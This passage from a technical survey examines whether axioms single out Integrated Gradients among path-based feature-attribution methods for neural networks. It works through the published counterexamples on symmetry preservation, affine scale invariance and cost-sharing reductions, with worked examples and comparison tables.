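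The idea is good, but the details are wrong as written. Lerma and Lucas noticed that the function in line 3 has two values at some points. If xᵢ is below a and xⱼ is above b, the definition makes f both 0 and (b − a)². The function also has a jump. When xⱼ is halfway between a and b, f rises towards (b − a)²/2 as xᵢ approaches b, but equals (b − a)² at xᵢ = b. Completeness can fail for functions with jumps.

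Their replacement is f = g(xᵢ)g(xⱼ), where g is 0 up to a, rises with slope 1 from a to b, and is constant after b. The constant should be b − a, but their printed formula has the equivalent of b, which reintroduces a jump unless a = 0. They also require the path to be strictly monotone. Line 4 needs some such condition, because a path that passed b and then turned back could re-enter the region where f varies.

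The comparison in line 4 has a subtler problem. An attribution depends on the partial derivative and also on how fast the feature itself is moving:

Aᵢ = ∫ (γⱼ − a) dγᵢ  and  Aⱼ = ∫ (γᵢ − a) dγⱼ

While xᵢ changes and xⱼ stays fixed, feature i can receive credit and feature j receives none, even though ∂ⱼf is larger there. We therefore need to compare areas, as in the x₁x₂ example, rather than the derivatives at each moment. With xᵢ plotted horizontally and xⱼ vertically, the path between t₁ and t₂ runs from (a, a) to (b, b) below the diagonal of a square. Feature i gets the area under the path, which is less than half the square, and feature j gets the rest.

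For example, one path follows the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1/4, 1/4), goes right to (3/4, 1/4), goes up to (3/4, 3/4), and follows the diagonal to (1, 1). Here a = 1/4 and b = 3/4, and the repaired f rises from 0 to 1/4. While x₁ moves right, g(x₂) is 0, so f stays at 0. While x₂ moves up, g(x₁) is 1/2 and g(x₂) rises by 1/2, so the whole increase of 1/4 is attributed to x₂. The two features are interchangeable and have equal values at both ends of the path, but their attributions are 0 and 1/4.

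With these repairs, the proof shows that if two features start equal and end equal, a symmetry-preserving path must keep them equal throughout. Line 1 limits the proof to that case. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 3), x₂ is always three times x₁, so differing coordinates don't show that a path isn't straight. Lerma and Lucas used endpoints like these in their 2021 counterexample.

### The exception for averages

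Sundararajan and colleagues used F = min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), to illustrate the exception they had conceded for the Shapley–Shubik average.

Along the straight line the features are (t, 3t), so the minimum is always x₁. Its derivative is 1 with respect to x₁ and 0 with respect to x₂, so IG gives (1, 0). Under Shapley–Shubik, whichever feature moves second gets the full 1, so averaging over the two orders gives (1/2, 1/2).

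IG's answer makes sense if x₁ is seen as the bottleneck, since x₂ is larger than it needs to be. The even split also makes sense, because the output would be 0 if either feature had stayed at its baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one to the other. Sundararajan and Najmi returned to the same function in 2020, with the input (5, 1), and again declined to choose between the two answers.

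The example also shows a drawback of IG, which is that a small change in the input can change its attributions sharply. At (1, 1.01), IG still gives (1, 0). At (1, 0.99), x₂ is the bottleneck and IG gives (0, 0.99). The Shapley–Shubik attributions change only from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.495, 0.495). Lundstrom and colleagues state more generally that when a model contains ReLU or max functions, the rate at which IG's attributions change with the input may have no fixed limit. That rate is limited if the model's gradient changes at a limited rate.

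No single monotone path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) matches the Shapley–Shubik average for every function. Suppose one did. For both x₁x₂ and x₁x₂², Shapley–Shubik gives feature 1 a share of 1/2, so ∫x₂ dx₁ and ∫x₂² dx₁ along the path would both equal 1/2. But x₂² is smaller than x₂ everywhere between 0 and 1, so the integrals can agree only if x₂ is 0 or 1 whenever x₁ changes. The path would have to run along the bottom edge to x₁ = 1/2, go straight up, and finish along the top edge. For x₁²x₂, that path gives feature 1 a share of 3/4, while Shapley–Shubik gives 1/2.

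Sundararajan and colleagues therefore had practical reasons for preferring IG. An exact Shapley–Shubik calculation is infeasible for images, and even sampling a few orders is slow. For a 100 × 100 image, each order takes 10,000 runs of the network, against 20 to 300 for IG. Shapley–Shubik also evaluates the network on patchworks of the input and the baseline, which may look very different from the training data. They speculated that this could distort the attributions. None of these objections is an axiom, and the last reflects the same worry about unnatural data that had made them distrust experiments.

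The exception covers many methods. *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)* (Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen, 2026) defines a family of averages with a step size m. For each order of the features, the first m move together along a straight line from baseline to input, then the next m, and so on. The attribution is the average over all orders. With m = 1 this is Shapley–Shubik, and with m equal to the number of features it is IG. Schut and colleagues prove that every member satisfies all six of the 2017 axioms. Every member also satisfies affine scale invariance and non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative attributions when no move from the baseline towards the input ever lowers the output.

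Adding a third feature that min(x₁, x₂) ignores produces a new answer. With m = 2, three pairs are equally likely to move first. If x₁ and x₂ move together, x₁ gets the credit, as in IG. If x₂ moves with the idle feature, x₁ moves last and gets the credit. If x₁ moves with the idle feature, x₂ moves last and gets the credit. The attribution is therefore (2/3, 1/3, 0), which lies between the answers of IG and Shapley–Shubik.

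### Two further claims in 2020

Sundararajan co-authored two more uniqueness claims in 2020. Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan restated the step from axioms to path methods in *Attribution in Scale and Space*. Sundararajan and Najmi gave a new characterisation of IG that does not mention paths. The table compares the four statements.

| Statement | Conditions | Methods said to remain | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
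| Proposition 2 (2017) | implementation invariance, dummy, linearity, completeness | path methods | Friedman's 2004 theorem |
| Theorem 1 (2017) | a single path, symmetry preservation | IG | proof in an appendix |
| Proposition 1 (Xu, 2020) | dummy, linearity, affine scale invariance, completeness | path methods | Friedman's 2004 theorem |
| Corollary 4.4 (Najmi, 2020) | linearity, dummy, affine scale invariance, proportionality, symmetry preservation | IG | a 1999 theorem of Friedman and Moulin |

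Xu and colleagues replaced implementation invariance with affine scale invariance and again cited Friedman instead of giving a proof. They used the proposition to justify Blur IG, a path method that starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it. After arguing for path methods in general, they used axioms about images to choose the path. Blurring should treat all directions alike, two blurs in a row should amount to one larger blur, and blurring should never create new detail. Together with continuity, these conditions single out the Gaussian blur.

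They also criticised symmetry preservation as a way of choosing a path for images. The axiom doesn't depend on where two pixels are, so they thought it suitable only for inputs without geometry, such as text. The same first step can lead to two different "unique" methods, depending on which axioms are added next.

However, Blur IG does not fit the proposition very well, because blurring mixes pixels. For example, a full blur of the two-pixel image (1, 0) replaces both values with their mean, giving (1/2, 1/2). For the model F = x₂, the output changes by −1/2 from the blurred image to the original. If pixel 1 is measured in units half as large, the image becomes (2, 0), its blurred copy becomes (1, 1), and the change is −1. The attribution to pixel 2 has doubled although neither pixel 2 nor the model has changed, which violates affine scale invariance. Changing the units of every pixel together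 does not cause this problem, and invariance to that change is the more natural requirement for photographs.

Both 2020 papers also invert the unit conversion in their formula for affine scale invariance, an axiom the 2017 paper does not list. In their version, if f₁(x) = f₂(x/2), then f₁ at x must have the same attribution as f₂ at 2x. For f₂(x) = x² with baseline 0 and x = 1, completeness makes the attribution 1/4 for f₁ and 4 for f₂, so no method that satisfies completeness can satisfy the axiom as printed. The intended condition, f₁(x) = f₂(2x), does not conflict with completeness.

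### Reducing a network to two cost functions

Sundararajan and Najmi acknowledged that when features are continuous, infinitely many methods satisfy dummy, completeness, linearity and symmetry preservation, which bears directly on the 2017 argument. They looked for the missing axioms in Friedman and Moulin's paper. To use its theorems, which are about non-decreasing cost functions, they first had to express a network, whose output can fall as well as rise, in terms of such functions. Their Theorem 4.1 does this for any method that satisfies linearity and affine scale invariance, if the model's partial derivatives are bounded.

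The construction first shifts each feature so that its baseline value is zero, and reverses the sign of any feature that decreases from baseline to input. Affine scale invariance guarantees that the attributions stay the same. Next, let p be the lowest value that any partial derivative of the transformed function takes. If p is negative, the construction adds −p(x₁ + … + xₙ) to the function. Neither the resulting function nor the added term ever decreases when a feature increases. By linearity, the attributions for the original function are those for the resulting function minus those for the added term.

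For example, take F = x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 1) and input (1, 0). The second feature falls, so let u₁ = x₁ and u₂ = 1 − x₂. Then F = u₁(1 − u₂), and both new variables go from 0 to 1. The lowest partial derivative is −1, so the added term is u₁ + u₂ and the sum is 2u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂. If the sum and the added term are treated as cost functions with demands of (1, 1), their Aumann–Shapley shares are (3/2, 1/2) and (1, 1), respectively. The difference is (1/2, −1/2), which is what IG gives for F directly. The two contributions cancel, and F is 0 at both the baseline and the input.

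Sundararajan and Najmi concluded that any characterisation of a cost-sharing rule carries over to the matching attribution method. Corollary 4.3 applies this to Shapley–Shubik, which they call Baseline Shapley, using demand monotonicity, and Corollary 4.4 applies it to IG, using proportionality. But a theorem about cost-sharing rules applies to an attribution method only if the method acts as a cost-sharing rule on both of the new problems, which includes never assigning a negative share. Lundstrom and colleagues later showed that linearity and affine scale invariance do not ensure this.

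Corollary 4.4 relies mainly on proportionality. Friedman and Moulin's theorem does not need symmetry as a separate condition. Sundararajan and Najmi say that proportionality forces a smooth transition from baseline to input. With a black baseline, IG evaluates the model on the same photograph at increasing brightness, whereas Baseline Shapley evaluates it on photographs with some pixels blacked out.

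Neither corollary includes completeness, and it matters whether the authors meant to include it. They call it "efficiency", define it alongside the other axioms as a property that a method may or may not satisfy, and comment that it "can be seen as part of the framing of the attribution problem". They list it in Theorem 4.2, the cost-sharing result behind Corollary 4.3, and their appendix uses the theorem to prove the corollary. So they rely on completeness but don't include it in their formal definition of an attribution method.

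Read literally, without it, Corollary 4.4 is false. Doubling every IG attribution gives a method that satisfies all five listed axioms. So does multiplying each feature's change by its partial derivative at the input,

Aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂ᵢF(x)

which is the plain-gradient method that the 2017 paper had rejected. It is linear, ignores dummy features and does not depend on units. If the output depends only on the sum of the features, all the partial derivatives are equal, so with a zero baseline the attributions are proportional to the features' values. When Lundstrom and Razaviyayn restated the result in 2025, they put completeness on the list.

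## Counterexamples to the symmetry step, 2021

Theorem 1 of the 2017 paper states that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry. Lerma and Lucas refuted this in March 2021 with another path method that preserves it. Their method uses a single path, which matters because Sundararajan and colleagues had already conceded that averages of paths are an exception. The same short paper also corrects the calculus behind completeness.

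### What the axiom forces

A path method has to choose a path for every pair of baseline and input. The 2017 proof deals with one pair, (0, …, 0) and (1, …, 1), where all the features start equal and end equal. Lerma and Lucas worked out what the axiom forces in general. Their own Theorem 1 concerns two features i and j that have the same baseline value and the same input value. If the path is smooth and strictly monotone, these two conditions are equivalent:

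1. γᵢ(t) = γⱼ(t) at every moment t.
2. Features i and j get equal attributions for every function in which they are interchangeable, as long as the function is Lipschitz and differentiable at almost every point of the path.

The first condition implies the second for the same reason that IG preserves symmetry. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) uses this argument to show that its curved path also preserves symmetry. The converse can be proved by using a better test function in the 2017 proof by contradiction.

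The theorem does not cover features that differ at the baseline or at the input, so the path can curve for those features. In a grey photograph with 256 brightness levels and a black baseline, pixels with the same final brightness have to brighten together. But there can be 255 such groups, excluding the pixels that stay black, and each group can brighten at a different time. For example, a path that is far from straight still preserves symmetry if it takes the brightest group to its final value first, then the next brightest, and so on.

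For text the axiom constrains even less, because the numbers in a word's embedding rarely match exactly.

### The path of Lerma and Lucas

The 2021 counterexample has two features. Let p be the baseline, q the input, and

K = (p₁ − p₂)² + (q₁ − q₂)²

The path is

γᵢ(t) = pᵢ + t(qᵢ − pᵢ) + t(t − 1) · K · sgn(qᵢ − pᵢ)

where sgn is 1 for positive numbers, −1 for negative numbers and 0 for zero. The first two terms are the straight line, and the third bends it. The factor t(t − 1) is zero at both ends, so the path still starts at the baseline and finishes at the input. K is zero exactly when the two features agree at both ends, so the path is straight whenever the axiom applies and usually curved when it doesn't.

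Lerma and Lucas write that the sign function makes the path monotone, and they conclude that requiring monotone paths would not rescue the 2017 theorem. The conclusion is right, but their path is not always monotone. Coordinate i changes at the rate

sgn(qᵢ − pᵢ) · [|qᵢ − pᵢ| + (2t − 1)K]

and at t = 0 the bracket equals |qᵢ − pᵢ| − K. If K is larger than the distance that a feature has to travel, the feature sets off in the wrong direction and later has to turn back.

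This happens on the path from (0, 0) to (0.1, 1), where K = 0.81. Feature 1 falls to about −0.16, returns to zero when t is about 0.88, and then rises to 0.1. If the feature is a pixel, the path passes through values darker than black. For F = x₁x₂ the attributions are about (0.17, −0.07), while IG gives (0.05, 0.05). Feature 2 gets a negative attribution even though no move from the baseline towards the input lowers the output.

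The slip is easily repaired by following the curved path whenever it is monotone and the straight line otherwise. The resulting method is a monotone path method that preserves symmetry, but it is not IG. For example, the curved path from (0, 0) to (1, 1/2) is monotone because K is 1/4, which is less than either feature's change. For F = x₁x₂, this path gives (11/48, 13/48), while IG gives 12/48 to each feature. Even without the repair, the original path counts as a path method under the 2017 paper's formal definition, which does not mention monotonicity.

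### A path that never turns back

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later gave a neater counterexample, for features that lie between 0 and 1:

γᵢ(t) = x′ᵢ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · t^((xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²)

Any positive power of t increases from 0 to 1 as t does, so no coordinate reverses direction. Features that start equal and end equal have the same exponent and stay equal throughout, so the method preserves symmetry. A feature that changes by less than 1 has an exponent below 1, so most of its change happens early.

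Take F = x₁x₂ again, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1/2). The exponents are 1 and 1/4, so x₁ = t and x₂ = ½t^(1/4). At t = 1/16, feature 1 has covered one sixteenth of its distance and feature 2 has already covered half. Feature 1 gets

A₁ = ∫₀¹ ½t^(1/4) dt = ½ · 4/5 = 0.4

The output changes by 1/2 in total, so completeness leaves 0.1 for feature 2. IG gives 0.25 to each.

The path has a smooth parametrization, even though t^(1/4) is infinitely steep at t = 0. Substituting t = s⁴ changes the coordinates to s⁴ and s/2, which are smooth and trace the same route. The attributions stay the same because they don't depend on the speed of travel.

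The table compares four monotone paths for this function and these endpoints. All four belong to methods that preserve symmetry.

| Path from (0, 0) to (1, 1/2) | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (IG) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Lerma and Lucas | 0.229 | 0.271 |
| Lundstrom and Razaviyayn | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Feature with the larger input value first | 0 | 0.5 |

The two features are interchangeable in F, but their attributions can range from an even split to one feature receiving everything. The symmetry axiom does not apply because the features have different values, 1 and 1/2.

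These counterexamples are stronger evidence against uniqueness than the Shapley–Shubik average was. Sundararajan and colleagues could set the average aside because it required too much computation for images and was not a single path. The path with exponents is a single path, satisfies all six of the 2017 axioms, and needs one gradient per step, like IG. Lundstrom and colleagues also concluded from the 2021 paper that computationally feasible single-path methods that satisfy all the axioms are easy to produce, although they are less simple than IG.

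The path depends on the features' units. If someone records feature 2 in units half as large, the input becomes (1, 1) and the model becomes u₁u₂/2, where u₁ and u₂ are the recorded values. The path is then the diagonal, and the attributions change from (0.4, 0.1) to (0.25, 0.25), although only the units have changed. Affine scale invariance forbids this, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn used that axiom to close the gap.

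### A stronger symmetry axiom

Before turning to units, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn tried the more obvious remedy of extending symmetry to features with unequal values. Write x* for the list x with entries i and j swapped. Their *strong symmetry preservation* requires that, if swapping features i and j never changes F, then

Aᵢ(x, x′, F) = Aⱼ(x*, x′*, F)

In other words, if two interchangeable features trade values at both the baseline and the input, they trade attributions too. A method that gives (0.4, 0.1) for x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1/2) must give (0.1, 0.4) at (1/2, 1). The original axiom is the special case where the swap leaves the input and the baseline unchanged.

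*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) draws a similar distinction between weak and strong symmetry, using the model x + y. The weak version requires equal attributions only when swapping the variables leaves the input unchanged, while the strong version requires them for every input. Because x + y has no interaction, every path method gives it the same attributions, so distinguishing between paths requires a function like the product xy.

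Strong symmetry preservation still does not single out the straight line. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's counterexample uses features between 0 and 2 and follows the straight line except in two cases:

- From (1, 0) to (2, 1), it goes through (2, 0).
- From (0, 1) to (1, 2), it goes through (0, 2).

The first detour starts by changing only x₁, so feature 1 gets F(2, 0) − F(1, 0). On the mirrored detour, feature 2 gets F(0, 2) − F(0, 1). These two attributions are equal for every symmetric F, as are the other two. For F = x₁x₂, the detours give (0, 2) and (2, 0), while IG gives (1/2, 3/2) and (3/2, 1/2).

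This method looks contrived because it differs from IG for only two pairs of endpoints. Excluding it by requiring the path to change gradually as the endpoints change would not make IG unique. The path with exponents changes gradually, and it also satisfies strong symmetry preservation, because swapping two features' values swaps their coordinates all along the path. The axiom only requires the paths for mirrored pairs of endpoints to mirror each other, so both can be curved.

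Such a requirement can still help in checking a new method. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) proves a related geometric property for its own path and notes that data-dependent paths do not automatically have it.

### Simplicity as the remaining argument

Lerma and Lucas still favor straight lines, which they consider the simplest paths that give the desired results. They call their own path an artificial modification and see no reason to use a curved path without justification. Sundararajan and colleagues had also appealed to simplicity in 2017, just before they introduced symmetry.

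This is a sensible reason for a default, but it is much weaker than a uniqueness theorem. Bending the path, for example to avoid regions where the gradient is noisy, does not in itself violate any of the six axioms. The choice then depends on whether the reason for bending it justifies a more complicated path.

Sarpong and Commey still repeated the refuted claim in July 2026, writing that the 2017 axioms, including symmetry preservation, single out the straight line within the classes of methods that the original papers consider. That restriction does not exclude the bent paths, because they define path methods, the class that the 2017 theorem covers. Sarpong and Commey add that each characterisation "fixes the attribution class and the path in advance", but if the path is already fixed, symmetry plays no part in selecting it.

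### Repairing the test function

The bent paths show that Theorem 1 is false for general endpoints. For features that start equal and end equal, the 2017 argument can still work with a continuous test function.

As an alternative to the function of Lerma and Lucas, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use one that a network with a multiplication layer and two ReLUs can compute:

F = ReLU(xᵢxⱼ − a²) − ReLU(xᵢxⱼ − b²) + a²

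Here a and b are the values at which the two coordinates separate and meet again. The function equals xᵢxⱼ while the product is between a² and b², and is constant outside that range. Suppose γᵢ is larger than γⱼ in between. Then, integrating over that stretch of the path,

Aᵢ = ∫γⱼ dγᵢ < ∫γᵢ dγᵢ = (b² − a²)/2 = ∫γⱼ dγⱼ < ∫γᵢ dγⱼ = Aⱼ

The middle value is half of the total change, so one feature gets less than half and the other gets more. On a path that goes right from (1/4, 1/4) to (3/4, 1/4) and then up to (3/4, 3/4), the attributions are 1/8 and 3/8, on either side of 1/4. This argument compares whole integrals, so it avoids the faulty comparison of derivatives at each moment. It requires a monotone path, but the path need not be strictly monotone.

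### Completeness and missing gradients

Cantor's staircase exposes a separate problem in the calculus behind completeness. The staircase is a function on the interval from 0 to 1 that is flat at height 1/2 over the middle third, flat at heights 1/4 and 3/4 over the middle thirds of the two remaining pieces, and so on forever. The flat parts have total length 1/3 + 2/9 + 4/27 + … = 1, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and IG attributes none of the function's rise to the input.

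The example refutes the 2017 statement of completeness, but it does not show that IG fails on real networks, because no finite ReLU network can compute the full staircase. A network can compute an early stage of the construction, though. After 20 rounds, the slope is zero on all but 0.03% of the interval and about 3,300 on the rest. The exact integral is 1, as completeness requires, but approximating it with a sum over a few hundred points can give a badly wrong result.

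The Lipschitz condition that Lerma and Lucas add excludes the staircase, whose steepness has no limit. If F is Lipschitz and the path γ is smooth, then F(γ(t)) is a Lipschitz function of t, so it equals its starting value plus the integral of its derivative. The chain rule splits that derivative into one term per feature wherever F is differentiable, and integrating each term gives that feature's attribution.

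Differentiability along the path has to be a separate condition. By Rademacher's theorem, a Lipschitz function is differentiable almost everywhere, but a line in the plane has no area, so the gradient can be undefined along an entire path. For max(x₁, x₂), this happens when the two features are equal at the baseline and equal at the input, because the path then lies on the diagonal. Symmetry preservation applies only in these cases, and for this function IG is undefined in all of them.

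Near such a crease, IG exists but can jump, as it does for min(x₁, x₂), and the jump can even reverse the signs of the attributions. For |x₁ − x₂|, the example used by Lundstrom and colleagues, IG with baseline (0, 0) gives (−1, 1.01) at the input (1, 1.01) and (1, −0.99) at (1, 0.99).

A more general theory can handle paths that run along a crease. Bolte and Pauwels (2019), in *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning*, replace the gradient at each point by a set D(x) of vectors. They call D a conservative field for F if, along every absolutely continuous curve, a class that includes all piecewise smooth paths,

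d/dt F(γ(t)) = v · γ′(t) for every v in D(γ(t))

at almost every moment t. For max(x₁, x₂) on the diagonal, D can contain all the vectors (s, 1 − s) with s between 0 and 1. Along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), each of them gives a rate of s + (1 − s) = 1, which is the correct rate. Completeness therefore holds whichever vector one picks.

Bolte and Pauwels prove that conservative fields exist for a large class of Lipschitz functions, including ReLU networks. They also prove that automatic differentiation, which software uses to compute gradients, produces conservative fields. *Piecewise smooth functions and conservative fields* (2026) proves that every continuous function made of finitely many smooth pieces has a conservative field.

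This gives the correct total but does not determine the individual attributions. If s stays the same along the diagonal, the attributions for max(x₁, x₂) are (s, 1 − s), and only s = 1/2 preserves symmetry. In practice, s depends on how the network is written. Both ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ and ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁ equal the maximum. Software commonly takes the derivative of ReLU at zero to be 0, which gives (0, 1) for the first formula and (1, 0) for the second. Both pairs add up to 1, as completeness requires, but each violates symmetry preservation, and the difference between them violates implementation invariance.

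## Counterexamples to the path-method step, 2022

The curved paths of 2021 undermine only the second step of the 2017 argument, which picks the straight line from among the path methods. The first step is Proposition 2, according to which only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. Lundstrom and colleagues refuted it in 2022 and gave counterexamples to two related results that Sundararajan had co-authored in 2020. All three results rely on cost-sharing theorems whose conditions neural networks do not meet.

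### Which of Friedman's assumptions matter

Lundstrom and colleagues compared the setting of Friedman's theorem with image classification. The two differ on almost every point.

| | Cost sharing | Image classifier | Way round the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | zero | any image | measure features from the baseline |
| Output at the baseline | zero | any number | subtract a constant |
| Effect of raising a feature | never lowers the output | either direction | add a linear function |
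| Smoothness | continuous derivatives | kinks allowed | a separate argument |
| Sign of attributions | never negative | either sign | none |

Most of these differences matter little. A constant depends on no feature, so by dummy and linearity, subtracting F(x′) from the model changes no attribution. If the model's slopes are bounded, adding the linear term that Sundararajan and Najmi used in 2020 makes the model non-decreasing, and completeness and dummy determine the attributions for that term.

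Friedman's theorem covers only cost-sharing rules that never charge negative shares. Attribution can't simply copy that restriction, because when a network's output is lower at the input than at the baseline, completeness forces at least one attribution to be negative. But the 2017 axioms also allow negative attributions in other cases.

### A detour that gives (1, −1)

The counterexample of Lundstrom and colleagues uses F = x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). The path goes up the left side of the unit square, across the top and down the right side, instead of straight along the bottom. The partial derivatives are ∂₁F = x₂ and ∂₂F = x₁, so the integral along each side is easy to compute.

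| Stretch of the path | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) to (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) to (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) to (1, 0) | 0 | −1 |
| Total | 1 | −1 |

The total is zero, as completeness requires when F is 0 at both endpoints. Linearity, dummy and implementation invariance also hold, as they do for every path. The method needs this detour for only one pair of endpoints and can use the straight line for all others.

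No ensemble of monotone paths gives the attribution (1, −1). A monotone path from (0, 0) to (1, 0) must keep x₂ at zero, so it stays on the bottom edge and gives (0, 0), as does any average of such paths. Lundstrom and colleagues argue more generally that if a function is non-decreasing and so is every coordinate of the path, no attribution can be negative, because the integrand for each feature is a product of two non-negative numbers.

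The detour refutes Proposition 2 if "path methods" means ensembles of monotone paths, which is what Friedman's theorem would have given. Read literally, the proposition allows a single path of any shape, so the detour is not a counterexample. The Shapley–Shubik average refutes this literal version, because a single path crosses each edge of the square a whole number of times, counting a backward crossing as −1, whereas Shapley–Shubik gives every edge a weight of 1/2.

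A path that goes round the square also produces a rule that cost sharing excludes. Suppose two agents each want one unit, and let c be the weight on agent 2 arriving first. Only the ban on negative shares keeps c between 0 and 1. The rule with c = 2 corresponds to a path that starts at (0, 0), goes once clockwise round the square, and then continues through (0, 1) to (1, 1). This path crosses the top edge twice forwards and the bottom edge once backwards.

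A backward step doesn't always take a method outside the monotone ensembles. If a path merely retraces its own steps, the two passes cancel. Fanale (2026), in *GRALIS*, a framework that combines several attribution methods, allows non-monotone paths and uses F = x₁x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1) to show that they go beyond monotone ensembles. Whether this function reveals the difference depends on the path. Consider the one that runs

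(0, 0) → (1, 0) → (1, ½) → (½, ½) → (½, 1) → (1, 1)

For x₁x₂, the non-monotone path gives attributions of (1/4, 3/4), the same as the monotone curve x₂ = x₁³. The difference shows up with the small network min(1, 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)), which never decreases as either input increases, yet the non-monotone path gives attributions of (−1, 2).

Non-monotone paths occur in practice. An extension of IG attributes a network's output to its hidden neurons. As the input moves along a straight line, the values of these neurons also trace a path, and a neuron can switch on and then off again. Lundstrom and colleagues cite this as a use for non-monotone path methods.

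### Adding the other axioms does not help

Lundstrom and colleagues, correcting Sundararajan and colleagues, pointed out that completeness implies Sensitivity(a) for monotone paths but not in general. For example, a rule that always attributes the whole change in output to the last feature is complete, but it attributes nothing to the first feature even when only that feature has changed.

Adding Sensitivity(a) to the axioms in Proposition 2 does not fix it, and neither does adding symmetry preservation. The path that Lerma and Lucas published in 2021 already shows this in its original, non-monotone form. A feature with the same value at both ends stays constant along their path, so Sensitivity(a) holds, and the other five axioms hold too. Yet for x₁x₂, the path from (0, 0) to (0.1, 1) gives feature 2 an attribution of about −0.07, which no ensemble of monotone paths can produce.

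### A loop that does not depend on units

Xu and colleagues' proposition assumes affine scale invariance instead of implementation invariance, and the three-sided detour does not refute it. If we record feature 2 in units half as large, the endpoints (0, 0) and (1, 0) keep the same coordinates because feature 2 is zero at both, but the model becomes x₁u₂/2, where u₂ is the recorded value. The same detour now gives attributions of (1/2, −1/2). They have halved although only the units have changed, so the detour violates affine scale invariance.

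Lundstrom and colleagues built a path that scales with the features. From (0, 0) to (1, 1), it goes once anticlockwise around the unit square and then follows the diagonal. The partial derivatives of F = x₁x₂² are x₂² with respect to x₁ and 2x₁x₂ with respect to x₂.

| Stretch of the path | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) to (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) to (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) to (0, 1) | −1 | 0 |
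| (0, 1) to (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) to (1, 1), diagonal | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Total | −2/3 | 5/3 |

For any other baseline x′ and input x, the method stretches this path to fit the box between them, giving it coordinates x′ᵢ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)·γᵢ(t), where γ(t) is the path on the unit square. A change of units stretches the box and the path together, so the attributions stay the same.

The method satisfies dummy, linearity, affine scale invariance and completeness. Since x₁x₂² never decreases on the square, an ensemble of monotone paths could not produce the −2/3. The method therefore refutes Xu and colleagues' proposition, on the same reading of "path methods" as before. The loop is also a second counterexample to the 2017 proposition, and it even satisfies Sensitivity(a). When only one feature changes, the box collapses to a line segment and the path runs back and forth along it, so the changed feature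 receives the whole difference.

### A single feature with the wrong sign

Theorem 4.1 of Sundararajan and Najmi uses linearity and affine scale invariance to write a method's attributions as the difference between the cost shares for two cost-sharing problems. Lundstrom and colleagues take "cost shares" to be non-negative, as in the Friedman and Moulin paper on which the theorem relies.

Their counterexample has one feature and simply reverses the sign of the change in output:

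A(x, x′, F) = F(x′) − F(x)

This method is linear in F, and it doesn't depend on units because it uses only the two outputs. For F(y) = y between 0 and 1, it gives an attribution of −1. The theorem would make −1 the difference between two non-negative shares, so the share being subtracted would be at least 1. But the method never gives a positive share for a cost that doesn't fall as demand rises.

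The counterexample refutes the theorem as printed, but the method it uses breaks completeness, which the theorem does not list. If completeness is added, the feature in a one-feature model must receive the whole change in output, so no one-feature counterexample is possible.

The loop method shows that the reasoning fails even with completeness restored. The method is complete, linear and independent of units, and it ignores dummy features. But in an ordinary cost-sharing problem, with cost x₁x₂² and demands of (1, 1), it produces a charge of −2/3, so it is not a cost-sharing rule. A uniqueness theorem about cost-sharing rules therefore doesn't apply to every method with these properties.

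This leaves Corollary 4.4, which uses proportionality to single out IG, without a valid proof. The corollary may still hold when completeness is included, because the loop method violates proportionality and so is not a counterexample. For ½(x₁ + x₂)² at (1, 1), proportionality and completeness require attributions of (1, 1), but the loop method gives (0, 2).

### What linearity and dummy do fix

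Since the axioms do not restrict attribution methods to monotone paths, Lundstrom and colleagues looked for what the axioms still imply. They showed in Lemma 1 that if a method satisfies linearity and dummy, and the model has a gradient everywhere, then the attribution to feature i depends only on the input, the baseline and the partial derivative ∂ᵢF.

If F and G have the same partial derivative with respect to feature i, then F − G doesn't depend on feature i. By the dummy axiom, the feature's attribution for F − G is zero, so by linearity its attributions for F and G are equal. For example, any method that satisfies both axioms must give feature 1 the same attribution for x₁x₂ and x₁x₂ + cos x₂.

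Lemma 1 and path methods both involve partial derivatives, but the lemma does not specify how a method must use them. A path method adds up the values of ∂ᵢF along a curve, while another method might use the rate at which ∂ᵢF changes at a single point.

With completeness added, the axioms determine part of each attribution outright. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* proves that, for a twice continuously differentiable model and any reference point x₀,

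Aᵢ(x, x′, F) = ∂ᵢF(x₀)·(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) + Aᵢ(x, x′, R)

where R is what remains of F after subtracting its linear approximation at x₀. If x₀ is the baseline and there are two features, R begins with terms in the squares of the two changes and in their product. Each square involves one feature, which receives all of it. The axioms don't say how to split the product.

The same paper bounds the attribution for R, so that every method satisfying the axioms stays close to the gradient term when the model is nearly linear. The bound needs the extra assumption that a small change in the model's output everywhere causes only a proportionately small change in its attributions, which IG does not satisfy. The function sin(k(x₁ − x₂)) stays between −1 and 1, but its partial derivatives along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) are k and −k, so IG gives (k, −k). Even if the function is multiplied by a small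 constant, a large enough k makes its attributions arbitrarily large.

### The conjecture about longer paths

All the two-feature counterexamples so far are non-monotone path methods. Lundstrom and colleagues asked whether the 2017 claim would hold if it allowed such paths. Their Conjecture 1 is that a method for networks satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance exactly when, for each baseline, it is an ensemble of paths of bounded length. The paths may turn back, cross themselves and go round in circles.

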